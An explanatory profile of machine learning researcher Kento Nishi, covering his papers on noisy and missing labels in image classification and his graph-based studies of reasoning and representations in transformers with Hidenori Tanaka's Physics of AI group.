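# Kento Nishi: from early machine learning research to the Physics of AI group at Harvard

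## Who is Kento Nishi, and what is known of his career?

Kento Nishi is a machine learning researcher. He published his first two papers from Lynbrook High School in San Jose, California, and his later ones from Harvard. His early work is about training image classifiers on mislabeled pictures. From late 2023 to 2025, he also wrote papers with a group under the physicist Hidenori Tanaka. The group studies how language models hold and use knowledge, mostly by giving them artificial problems whose structure the researchers fully know. Nishi has six conference papers from 2021 to 2025. He is first author of four, sharing that position equally with a colleague on two.

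### Networks, weights, loss and representations

All six papers are about neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its first layer takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or codes for words, multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. It then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer gives the answer. In Nishi's 2021 papers, the networks have 18 layers, the inputs are mostly colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and the answer is a list of probabilities, one for each category the picture might belong to.

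Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training typically starts from random weights and changes them little by little so as to lower the training loss, which is a number for how wrong the current answers are. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels*, write as

l(θ) = −Σ yᵀ log h_θ(x)

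Here θ stands for all the weights, h_θ(x) for the probabilities the network gives for picture x, and y for the label, written as a list with a 1 for the labelled category and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying by y removes everything except the probability of the labelled category. So the loss on a single picture is minus the logarithm of that probability, and the sum runs over all the pictures. If a picture is labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the picture adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 10% it adds about 2.3. For every weight, the training program computes whether nudging it up or down would lower the loss, and nudges it that way. It repeats this many thousands of times.

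The formula compares the network's answer only with the label, so if someone has marked the cat as a dog, training pushes the network towards "dog". Researchers call such wrong labels "label noise".

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives probabilities for the next one. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that computes at each position how much to draw on each earlier token, then mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. The "label" is the token that actually came next, so the same loss works and nobody has to annotate the data. Transformers vary widely in size. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers from scratch, while Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in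 *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a ready-made model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Nishi is a co-author of both papers.

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. This list is called a representation, and it encodes the input at a given point in the network. One can treat the numbers as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions and look at which inputs lie close together. Sometimes the layout is orderly. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) projected a Llama model's representations of the days of the week onto two dimensions and found that they formed a ring, as did those of the months of the year.

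After training, a model's weights stay fixed and are the same for every input, but the model computes its representations anew for each text. Nishi's two papers from 2025 both study representations. In one, Park and colleagues change the prompt without changing the weights. In the other, Nishi and colleagues change the weights to overwrite a single fact.

### From San Jose to Harvard

Nishi's first paper, *Improving Label Noise Robustness with Data Augmentation and Semi-Supervised Learning (Student Abstract)* (Nishi, Ding and colleagues, 2021), is a two-page abstract for the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It lists his affiliation as Lynbrook High School. His co-authors Yi Ding, Alex Rich and Tobias Höllerer all worked at the Four Eyes Lab, part of the computer science department at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Nishi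 probably came to work with them through the university's Research Mentorship Program, which brings school students into university research and which the four thank in their acknowledgements. Later that year, the same four published a full-length paper on label noise at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, with Nishi and Ding as equal first authors.

ML Anthology's *Nishi, Kento*, an index page of his machine learning publications, lists nothing for 2022. The next entry is a late 2023 workshop paper at the NeurIPS conference on how transformers navigate graphs, with Nishi as fourth of seven authors and Tanaka as the last. It is the earliest trace of his work with Tanaka's group. The full version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, and by February of that year Khona and colleagues listed his affiliations as Harvard's Center for Brain Science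 and a laboratory of the company NTT.

He had not given up computer vision. Also in 2024, Nishi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Joint-Task Regularization for Partially Labeled Multi-Task Learning*, took on the problem of missing labels, where one network must learn several visual tasks and each picture has labels for only some of them. This was a separate collaboration, with Junsik Kim, Wanhua Li and Hanspeter Pfister of Harvard's engineering school, and Kim shares the first place with him. It is also the paper that ties the two halves of his career together. Its code sits in the same GitHub account as the code for the 2021 CVPR paper, so the Lynbrook student and the Harvard researcher are the same person. (The long-distance runner in World Athletics' *Kento Nishi* is someone else.)

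Both papers from 2025 are about representations and came out of work with Tanaka. The first appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, and its title uses the conference's abbreviation. The second, at ICML, is the first paper with this group on which Nishi is lead author. Nishi, Tanaka and Ekdeep Singh Lubana are its three contacts for readers.

| Year and venue | Paper | Nishi's place | Affiliation given for him |
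|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, AAAI (student abstract) | Nishi and colleagues, *Improving Label Noise Robustness* | First of four | Lynbrook High School |
| 2021, CVPR | Nishi and colleagues, *Augmentation Strategies* | First of four, equal with Ding | Lynbrook High School |
| 2024, CVPR | Nishi and colleagues, *Joint-Task Regularization* | First of four, equal with Kim | Harvard University |
| 2024, ICML | Khona and colleagues | Fifth of eight | Harvard Center for Brain Science; NTT Physics and Informatics Lab |
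| 2025, ICLR | Park and colleagues | Sixth of eight | CBS-NTT Program; Harvard engineering school |
| 2025, ICML | Nishi and colleagues, *Representation Shattering* | First of six | Harvard College; CBS-NTT Program; NTT Physics and Informatics Lab |

Author order is a rough guide to who did what. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last authors have usually supervised it. On the 2024 graph paper, for instance, Lubana and Tanaka are listed last, with a note marking them as equal advisers. Being listed fifth or sixth out of eight is consistent with a real but smaller contribution, so the three papers with Tanaka's group are not equally good evidence of Nishi's own research.

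Nishi's page in the CSAuthors database lists the same six papers. ML Anthology lists eight entries because it counts the 2023 workshop paper and a 2024 workshop version of the ICLR paper separately. As of July 2026, it listed nothing by him from that year. Indexes of conference papers can run months behind, so this is only weak evidence that he published nothing new.

### The Harvard program and the NTT group

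"Harvard's Physics of AI group" is a loose name for a joint arrangement between the university and NTT Research, a company that the Japanese telecommunications firm NTT opened in California in 2019 to do basic research. One of the company's original laboratories is the Physics and Informatics (PHI) Lab, where much of the work is on computing with light. Hidenori Tanaka became a group leader there in 2020 and built a small team working on neural networks. According to his website, the team physically moved to Harvard's Center for Brain Science in March 2022, and Harvard and NTT Research set up the CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence at the center in April 2024.

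On 10 April 2025, NTT Research (2025) announced that it was splitting Tanaka's team off from the PHI Lab as an independent Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group, headed by Tanaka, and that the group would continue to collaborate with the Center for Brain Science. NTT Research now calls the group a laboratory on its web page, *PAI Lab*.

It seems safer to treat the program at Harvard and the group at NTT Research as two bodies with one leader and overlapping members. In a second release, two weeks after the first, NTT Research (2025) listed them as separate affiliations in its author lists, and the World Economic Forum's 2026 profile, *Hidenori Tanaka*, still gives both of his titles. However, the same release described the group as "formerly known as the Harvard University CBS-NTT Fellowship Program", which suggests that the program had become the group.

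Three of Nishi's collaborators recur often enough to need an introduction:

- Hidenori Tanaka took his doctorate in applied physics at Harvard and was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford before he joined NTT.
- Ekdeep Singh Lubana was a postdoctoral fellow at NTT Research when the company announced the group, and is a co-author of all three of Nishi's main papers with Tanaka.
- Maya Okawa is a research scientist at NTT Research, and is likewise a co-author of all three.

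These three made up what NTT Research called the new group's core team. Nishi's position is less clear. In the second release, NTT Research listed Lubana and Okawa under both the program and the NTT group, but Nishi only under the program and Harvard's engineering school. Yet two of his papers, including the ICML paper that came out after the split, list NTT's PHI Lab as one of his affiliations. This shows a working relationship with the company's researchers, but not that NTT employed him. By the time the later paper came out, PHI Lab was also an outdated affiliation for Tanaka's team.

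The "physics" in all these names refers mainly to a way of working. In its launch announcement, NTT Research said the group aimed, among other things, to build artificial settings that researchers can control systematically, as in experimental physics, and to observe step by step how an AI system learns and predicts in them. The three papers Nishi wrote with the group fit this description. Each starts from a graph that the researchers designed, so they know exactly what the model ought to learn and can check its behaviour or its representations against that. Part of the motivation is safety. According to his profile at MATS, a training program for researchers in AI alignment, Hidenori Tanaka leads a "Science of AI for Alignment" group inside the Harvard program.

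### Software and present position

Apart from his papers, Nishi is best known for LiveTL, a browser extension that picks out the translations viewers post in the chat of YouTube and Twitch streams and shows them separately. He also wrote torch-pitch-shift, a package that quickly changes the pitch of audio clips and is useful for making altered copies of training data.

The latest first-hand evidence of Nishi's position is the June 2025 version of the ICML paper, which lists his affiliations as Harvard College (the university's undergraduate school), the CBS-NTT program and NTT's PHI Lab, and gives a Harvard College email address. In *Kento Nishi*, his undated Mozilla developer profile for browser add-ons, he calls himself an AI researcher and web developer at Harvard. The Chrome Web Store page *LiveTL* lists an update to the extension on 17 November 2025 and still names him as the person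 offering it, but doesn't show where he worked. No dated source after June 2025 gives his position, so any statement about a degree, graduation date or employer would be a guess.

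## What did his computer vision research find about wrong and missing labels?

Nishi's three computer vision papers, two on wrong labels and one on missing ones, all address the expense of labelling data well. They use the network's own predictions to provide some of the labels, which is risky because the network can learn to repeat its own mistakes.

### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

Label noise usually comes from cheap data collection. Clothing1M, a standard dataset for studying such noise, has a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels that software extracted from the surrounding text.

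A large network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, but it tends to fit the right ones first. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks learn simple patterns, shared by many examples, before they memorise the exceptions. A cat picture labelled "cat" looks like thousands of others with that label, so learning from those lowers the network's loss on this one too. If the picture is labelled "dog" instead, the loss stays high until the network memorises that particular picture. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), a vast number of methods rely on this difference.

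Without protection, memorising wrong labels greatly reduces accuracy. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) ran ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, after randomising half the labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures peaked at 79.4%, then fell to 57.9% by the end of training.

In this kind of artificial noise, called symmetric, a program picks a given share of the pictures and gives each a label drawn at random from all the categories. Some of these labels are correct by chance, so "90% noise" on CIFAR-10 leaves only about 81% of the labels wrong, as *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) points out. About 19% of the cats are still labeled "cat", while each of the nine wrong categories gets 9%. Learning is possible only because the correct label is still the most common. Asymmetric noise instead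 swaps similar categories, such as deer and horse, which is closer to the mistakes people make.

### The method the 2021 papers built on

DivideMix was the leading method when Nishi and his co-authors began. It works in four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** Two networks train briefly on all the labels as they stand. On CIFAR-10 this takes 10 epochs (passes through the data).
2. **Sorting.** The program computes the loss on every picture and fits two bell curves to the results, one for low losses and one for high. The probability w that a picture belongs to the low curve serves as the probability that its label is right. If w is below a threshold, usually 0.5, the program discards the label.
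3. **Relabelling.** A picture without a label gets a pseudo-label, which is the average of both networks' predictions for it. A picture that keeps its label y gets a blend, w·y + (1 − w)·p, where p is the prediction of the network in training.
4. **Learning.** The program sharpens these labels, making the likeliest category likelier still, and trains on them. Then it goes back to step 2.

Each network sorts the pictures for the other. If a network sorted its own, it would keep classifying the wrong labels it had already memorised as correct, because their loss would be low.

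### One set of pictures for judging, another for learning

Data augmentation makes memorising harder because it alters the pictures each time the network trains on them. DivideMix used only weak augmentation, meaning random cropping and mirroring. Strong augmentation adds changes such as rotation, shearing and inverted colours. It gives the network more variety to learn from, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise, which raises the loss whether or not the label is correct.

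In their CVPR paper, Nishi and colleagues therefore used weakly altered copies for sorting and pseudo-labels, and strongly altered copies for updating the weights, a method they called Augmented Descent, or AugDesc. They credit the weak-strong pairing to FixMatch, a 2020 method for training on partly unlabelled data, and describe their own step as separating the pictures used for analysing the loss from those used for learning.

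Suppose the training set has a cat labelled "dog". The probabilities in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is DivideMix's. After warm-up, the first network processes a weakly altered copy and gives "dog" a probability of 10%. That is a loss of about 2.3, which falls under the high curve, so the second network receives the picture without its label. Both networks then process two more weakly altered copies, and their average prediction is 60% cat, 20% dog and 20% deer. Sharpening squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 82% cat and 9% for each of the others. The second network then trains on a strongly altered copy, perhaps rotated and with odd colours, using this pseudo-label as the target instead of "dog". DivideMix also blends each picture with another one, and their labels in the same proportion.

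If the sorting fails, blending and sharpening make the error worse. If the program had given the label a w of 0.7, the blend would have been 76% dog, and sharpening would have raised that to 94%. The network would then learn the wrong label with high confidence. Strong augmentation therefore helps little if it spoils the sorting.

The same risk arises during warm-up, when the losses for correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures first separate. Nishi and colleagues applied strong augmentation to a growing share of the training batches at 90% noise and plotted the losses after 20 epochs. Too much strong augmentation raised the losses for correctly labelled pictures and lowered them for mislabelled ones, so the two groups overlapped. A plausible reason is that a heavily distorted cat no longer looks much like the other cats, so the network loses the shared pattern that should have set the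 correct labels apart.

On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, AugDesc reached 91.9% accuracy with a weakly augmented warm-up but only 35.3% with a strongly augmented one. The strongly augmented run ended at 10%, the same as random guessing. At 20% and 50% noise, the choice made almost no difference, though strong warm-up did slightly better at 50%.

### Results on artificial noise

The main comparison keeps DivideMix fixed and changes only how it alters the pictures. The figures are the best test accuracy in percent.

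| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 8.0 |
| Weak, one set for everything (original DivideMix) | 96.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 31.5 |
| Strong, one set for everything | 96.5 | 70.5 | 79.9 | 40.5 |
| Weak for judging, separate weak set for learning | 96.3 | 36.1 | 78.9 | 30.3 |
| Strong for judging, separate strong set for learning | 96.5 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 38.9 |
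| Weak for judging, strong for learning | 96.3 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 41.2 |

The main result is a rise in accuracy from 76.0% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, which removes about two thirds of the errors. This result is also most of the evidence for using separate sets of augmentations. At 20% noise, using strong augmentation for everything did as well as using separate sets, or slightly better. On CIFAR-100 (the same number of pictures in 100 categories) at 90% noise, strong augmentation alone produced almost all of the gain.

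That column is also erratic. Using two separate weak sets scored 36.1%, far below 76.0% for a single weak set, though the change looks minor. The tables give single figures, with no spread over repeated runs. Chen and colleagues later found that training under heavy noise can be unstable because the curve-fitting sometimes fails and marks more than 95% of the pictures as probably correctly labeled. The gain at 90% is too big to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain.

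The strong augmentation came from AutoAugment, a program that had learned which changes work well from 5,000 pictures in the original dataset. Someone with only noisy labels would not have had that help, so Nishi and colleagues also tested RandAugment, which needs just two settings and no such training. With RandAugment, accuracy at 90% noise was 89.6% on CIFAR-10, which kept most of the earlier gain, and 36.8% on CIFAR-100, which kept about half.

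At moderate noise the improvements were small. On CIFAR-10 with weak warm-up, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.4% at 50% symmetric noise, and from 93.4% to 94.6% at 40% asymmetric noise. At 80% symmetric noise, accuracy was 93.8%, compared with the 93.2% that Li and colleagues had reported for DivideMix. The CVPR tables list that baseline as 92.3% in one place and 92.9% in another, apparently by mistake, which makes the gain look bigger. When the strategy was added to other methods at 20% noise without retuning, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 4.8 points to a loss of 0.6.

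Much of the big gain had already appeared in the AAAI student abstract. There Nishi and colleagues changed a different part of DivideMix, the term that rewards the two networks for agreeing about unlabelled pictures. Originally both networks saw the same altered copies. The abstract replaced this with

‖p₁(Aug(x)) − p₂(Aug(x))‖²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' predictions and each Aug(x) is a separate random alteration of picture x. The networks now had to agree about a picture even when they saw different versions of it. The alterations included rotation and changes of brightness, contrast and hue. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.1% at 50% noise and from 76.0% to 87.5% at 90%, which is 11.5 of the 15.9 points that the CVPR paper later gained. The abstract did not yet separate judging from learning, and it used only one dataset. Its plans for future work included CIFAR-100,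 Clothing1M, asymmetric noise and learned augmentations, and the CVPR paper covered all four.

### A much smaller gain on real mistakes

On Clothing1M, AugDesc reached 75.11%, compared with 74.76% for DivideMix and 74.81% for ELR+, the best earlier method in the comparison. The gain was almost 16 points on artificial noise but only 0.3 here, and it depended on strong augmentation during warm-up. The version with weak augmentation during warm-up, which did so well at 90% noise, scored 74.72%, just below DivideMix.

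Part of the explanation is probably that Clothing1M is not very noisy. The 2021 CVPR paper puts its noise at about 61.54%, but *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) gives roughly 38.5%, and *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) about 38%. Since 61.54 and 38.46 add up to 100, the CVPR figure looks like the share of correct labels, not wrong ones. The tests with artificial noise also showed gains of only about a point at around 40% noise.

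Real labelling mistakes also differ from artificial ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labelling errors on the CIFAR pictures with artificial errors at the same rate, and found that networks memorised the human errors more easily. People tend to mislabel ambiguous pictures. A fox-like dog labelled "fox" has some fox features, so the network can fit the wrong label early, and a low loss is no longer good evidence that the label is right. AugDesc keeps distorted pictures out of the loss used to judge labels, but it can't do much when that loss is already a weak guide to which labels are wrong.

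### What later work did with the idea

Other researchers soon adopted this separation. Chen and colleagues, whose method adjusts doubtful labels instead of discarding them, used weak augmentation to judge labels and strong augmentation to learn, and cited Nishi and colleagues for the idea. On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, they reached 92.8%, compared with 89.6% for AugDesc, with both using RandAugment. Their score fell to 48.7% when they replaced strong augmentation with weak. On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, they reached 37.5%, which is higher than AugDesc with RandAugment but lower than the 41.2% AugDesc reached with AutoAugment. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) also combines weak and strong augmentation. It sets almost the same two conditions as the CVPR paper, that augmentation should help the network generalise and that it should not disturb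 the loss modelling.

The 2021 scores and, to some extent, the tests are now outdated. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) also tests on human-labelled versions of the CIFAR datasets and on noise whose likelihood depends on the image. Some work on Clothing1M also no longer treats every label as suspect. For instance, the method in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses clean data to guide its corrections.

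### When labels are missing

The 2024 CVPR paper is about networks that do several visual tasks at once. A robot might need, for every pixel, the kind of object it belongs to (segmentation), its distance (depth) and the direction the surface faces (surface normals). One network can share most of its computation between these tasks, and information from one task can help with another, since the edge of an object is often also a jump in depth.

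Labeling a picture for every task is hard. Marking the objects in one street picture from the Cityscapes dataset took over an hour and a half on average, and measuring depth requires carefully aligned sensors. It is much easier to collect pictures that are each labeled for only some of the tasks.

The simplest way to handle missing labels is to train each output only on the pictures that have its label, but then a depth label does little to improve the segmentation. Wei-Hong Li, Xialei Liu and Hakan Bilen addressed this problem in 2022 and, according to *Box for Mask and Mask for Box* (2024), coined the name "multi-task partially supervised learning". Their MTPSL method learns a shared space for each pair of tasks, in which the prediction for an unlabelled task has to agree with the true label of a labelled one. The number of pairs becomes a problem as tasks are added, because K tasks have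 K(K − 1) ordered pairs, which is 6 for three tasks and 42 for seven.

Nishi and colleagues replaced all the pairs with one space, and called the method Joint-Task Regularization (JTR). For each picture, it makes two stacks. The first, Ŷ, holds the network's predictions for every task. The second, Y, holds the true labels, with the network's own predictions filling the gaps, so they act as pseudo-labels. A second network, the encoder g, compresses each stack into a short code, and training adds three terms to the usual loss on the labelled tasks:

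L = L_labelled + 4 · distance(g(Ŷ), g(Y)) + 2 · (rebuilding error for Ŷ + rebuilding error for Y)

The distance term pulls the predictions towards the partly true stack. Where a label is missing, both stacks contain the same prediction, so comparing them pixel by pixel would give the network no training signal for that task. But the encoder compresses all the tasks together, so changing the segmentation prediction can change the distance between the two codes even if only the depth has a true label. The depth label can therefore influence the segmentation.

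The rebuilding terms stop the encoder from making the distance zero by giving every stack the same code. A decoder has to rebuild each stack from its code, so the code must keep information about the stack. Without these terms, the average gain in one test on the indoor dataset NYU-v2 fell from 21.9% to 15.9%.

The researchers tested JTR on three fully labelled datasets after hiding some of the labels. The table gives JTR's average improvement over training only on the available labels.

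| Dataset | Labels left on each picture | MTPSL | JTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-v2 (indoor scenes, 3 tasks) | One | +11.0% | +14.0% |
| NYU-v2 | One or two | +19.7% | +21.9% |
| Cityscapes (2 tasks) | One | +6.7% | +8.2% |
| Taskonomy (7 tasks) | One | +2.0% | +3.5% |
| Taskonomy | One to six | +1.3% | +4.1% |

JTR's lead over MTPSL is better supported than the size of either method's gain over the baseline. For NYU-v2 and Cityscapes, the researchers copied the baseline from the earlier paper, which had not used the same augmentation. With matching augmentation, the second NYU-v2 row becomes +8.1% for MTPSL and +10.1% for JTR, which halves the gains but leaves JTR about two points ahead. JTR also led by 2.9 points over three repeated runs in the same setting. Compared with a separate network for each task, JTR did better on NYU-v2 but 9.4% worse on average on Cityscapes, so sharing one network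 reduced accuracy there.

JTR's clearest advantage over MTPSL is that it takes less time and memory to train. Training on Taskonomy took 105 hours with JTR, 223 with MTPSL, and 97 without relating the tasks. JTR also used about 30% less memory than MTPSL. With only two or three tasks, the extra encoder and decoder cancelled out this advantage, and on Cityscapes, JTR took an hour and a half longer than MTPSL.

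JTR also did better than the other methods when one task had far more labels than the rest. When the researchers added 47,584 pictures with only depth labels to the 795 training pictures of NYU-v2, plain training gave worse results on every task, even depth. MTPSL improved segmentation and depth but did much worse on surface normals. JTR also improved segmentation and depth, and did only slightly worse on surface normals.

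Later methods have also improved on the baseline that JTR beat. *Multi-Task Label Discovery via Hierarchical Task Tokens for Partially Annotated Dense Predictions* (2024) reports gains of 9.63% and 8.62% over the pairwise method on NYU-v2. These margins are wider than JTR's, though results from separate papers are only loosely comparable. In *Task Prototype-Based Knowledge Retrieval for Multi-Task Learning from Partially Annotated Data*, Oh, Kim and Kim (2026) object to relying on predictions for unlabelled tasks, because those predictions are often wrong and can mislead the other tasks. They instead learn a stored summary of each task from the pictures that have labels for it. They compare their method with MTPSL and not with JTR, but their objection also applies to JTR, which fills the gaps in its target with such predictions.

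JTR's other main limit is that it only handles tasks with an output for every pixel. Nishi and colleagues left open how to include tasks with other kinds of output, such as a single label for a whole picture. *Box for Mask and Mask for Box* took a step in that direction by combining segmentation with object detection, which outputs a set of boxes.

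## What did the graph experiments show about how transformers reason and represent?

Both papers on which Nishi is a middle author use artificial problems, called synthetic tasks. With an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a right answer came from reasoning or from a similar passage in its huge training set. In a synthetic task, researchers choose the training data. They can hold back particular questions, check every step of an answer, and change one property of the data at a time.

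The results are limited mainly to small models and artificial data. Khona and colleagues mostly trained two-layer transformers on graphs of 200 points and showed them every link during training, so any mistake should come from combining links badly rather than from never having seen one. Large models also get single steps wrong, and ordinary language has no fixed underlying graph, so Khona and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test on large models. Park and colleagues put an artificial problem into the prompt of a pretrained language model, which let them study a real language model but gave them no control over what it had already learned.

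### When writing out the steps helps

Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. To study why, Khona and colleagues reduced reasoning to finding a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. Many multi-step problems have this form. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, each arrangement of the discs is a node and each legal move is a link.

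The links in their graphs run one way. For example, in a four-node graph with the links A→B, B→C, A→C and C→D, there is a path from A to D but none from D to A. Given the goal D and the start A, one model learned to output "path" or "no path" immediately. Another learned to write the route first, so it would output C, then D, then "path".

The model that wrote out its steps was more accurate than the one that didn't on pairs of nodes that were not in the training data. The advantage was larger on a layered graph, where links run only from one layer to the next and routes are long, than on a graph with random links. Khona and colleagues then limited the length of the training paths and tested on longer ones. Writing out the steps helped more when the training paths were shorter.

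Their explanation is that the model has to combine pieces it has seen separately. A model that writes out the route only has to choose one link at a time, with each node it writes becoming part of its next input, while a model that answers directly has to work out the whole connection in a single pass through its two layers. This also fits the finding that writing out the route helped less when the graph had more links, since more pairs of nodes then have a short route between them. The advantage remained even when up to 20% of the training tokens were replaced with random ones.

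To see how a model chooses the next link, Khona and colleagues trained a stripped-down version with a single attention layer. This version attended almost only to the goal and the current node, and a short formula could imitate it:

next node = the node x with the largest e_x · (v_goal + v_current)

Here e_x is the list of numbers that encodes a candidate node x, and v_goal and v_current are the lists that the attention layer extracts for the goal and the current node. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. On 500 new pairs, the formula was right 99.8% of the time and the trained model 99.6%. In a larger test, more than 75% of their routes were identical.

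The product of e_x and v_goal tended to be larger for nodes closer to the goal. At A, with D as the goal, C would therefore score higher than B, because C is one link from D and B is two. This probably explains why the models preferred short routes. On the random graph, their paths were shorter on average than the real paths between the same nodes. Shorter paths do no harm in this task, but Khona and colleagues point out that in real reasoning they could mean skipping an important step.

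They also asked the model for a route between the same two nodes 3,000 times, at temperatures from 0 to 3. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. Higher temperatures produced more distinct routes but also more invalid ones, so a moderate setting gave the largest number of distinct valid routes. During training, the model first learned not to invent links. It began to improve at reaching the goal only after about 200 training steps.

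In the last set of experiments, the prompt contained example routes. Khona and colleagues made ten separate graphs and joined several of them into a chain, in an order that varied from prompt to prompt. The examples showed which graph led to which, and the model had to cross the whole chain. It could follow orders it had not seen in training, but it failed when there were more than four graphs between the first and the last, the most in its training data. When the examples showed two different chains to the same goal, the model was much more likely to follow whichever came first.

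Khona and colleagues suggest that large models will also fail on chains of reasoning longer than those in their training data, but results from a two-layer model are weak evidence for such a broad prediction.

### Words on a hidden grid

Park and colleagues studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt alone. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step, and wrote down each word they reached. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to predict the next word. In a version with the words on a ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

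Park and colleagues write in their contributions statement that four of them devised the task, inspired by discussions and experiments with Maya Okawa and Nishi in a related project on pretraining. They do not credit Nishi with any of the paper's experiments, proofs or writing. The related project was probably the study of knowledge editing, which also arranges entities in rings.

The researchers averaged each word's representation over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew, the plot turned into a slightly distorted grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The effect was clearest in the deeper layers. In the ring version, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were in the prompt's ring. Four other Llama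 and Gemma models gave similar results.

To measure the fit between the representations and the graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all linked pairs of words i and j

Here h_i is the average representation of word i, and the double bars are the distance between two representations. Suppose the graph is a row of three words, apple–bird–car, and each representation is a single number. With "apple" at 0, "bird" at 1 and "car" at 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If "bird" and "car" swap places, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. A low energy means linked words have similar representations. The energy would also be zero if every word had the same representation, but the plots show this did not happen.

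The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict. They suggested that the model in effect minimises the energy. In support, they proved that if representations minimise the energy without becoming identical, their two leading directions give the spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph.

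They also tested what happens when the prompt conflicts with what the words usually mean, by putting the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual ring still dominated the representations, taking up the two leading directions, while the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with a long enough prompt, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order, so the model could act on the prompt without the new arrangement replacing the old one.

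These results show that the grid and the correct predictions appear at around the same time, but not that one causes the other. To test for causation, Park and colleagues tried moving a word on the grid by changing its representation in the two leading directions to match another word's. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, it was in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. They concluded that these directions have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

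### Could the model simply be copying?

There is a simpler way to do well on this task, which is to repeat a word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues considered this and compared the model's accuracy with the chance that a given word has already appeared at least once:

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

where n is the number of words on the graph and l is the length of the prompt. The curves did not match. But this formula assumes that the model copies perfectly after seeing a word once. For 16 words it passes 99% within 100 words of prompt, whereas the real model needs about 1,000 to reach 90% accuracy. Park and colleagues also tried a version in which the model must see a word twice, and it fitted no better. These comparisons rule out instant, perfect copying, but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition.

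Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that copying of this second kind is enough. Induction circuits are a known mechanism in transformers, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had studied at the AI company Anthropic. They consist of two kinds of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer:

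- **Previous-token heads** add information about the preceding word to each position in the text.
- **Induction heads** use that information to find words that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current word, and make those words likelier as the next prediction.

If "apple bird" occurred earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" comes up. Consecutive words in a walk are neighbours, so this prediction is always valid.

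Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Arditi identified the ones that behave most like each kind, and switched them off.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads only lowered accuracy to about 85%. The row for induction heads is the strongest evidence against the original reading. With those heads switched off, the grid stays intact but the model no longer predicts well, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions.

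Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product. Previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which on a walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, each word ends up as a blend of itself and its neighbours:

new e_i = e_i + the average of e_j over all neighbours j of word i

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random lists of 4,096 numbers, and the plotted results formed a clear grid. The experiment in which Park and colleagues moved words also fits this account. If the representation of "apple" becomes more like that of "car", an induction head may simply copy what followed "car".

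Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so it is unclear why the grid appears only after many words. The blending formula also leaves out most of what a real transformer does.

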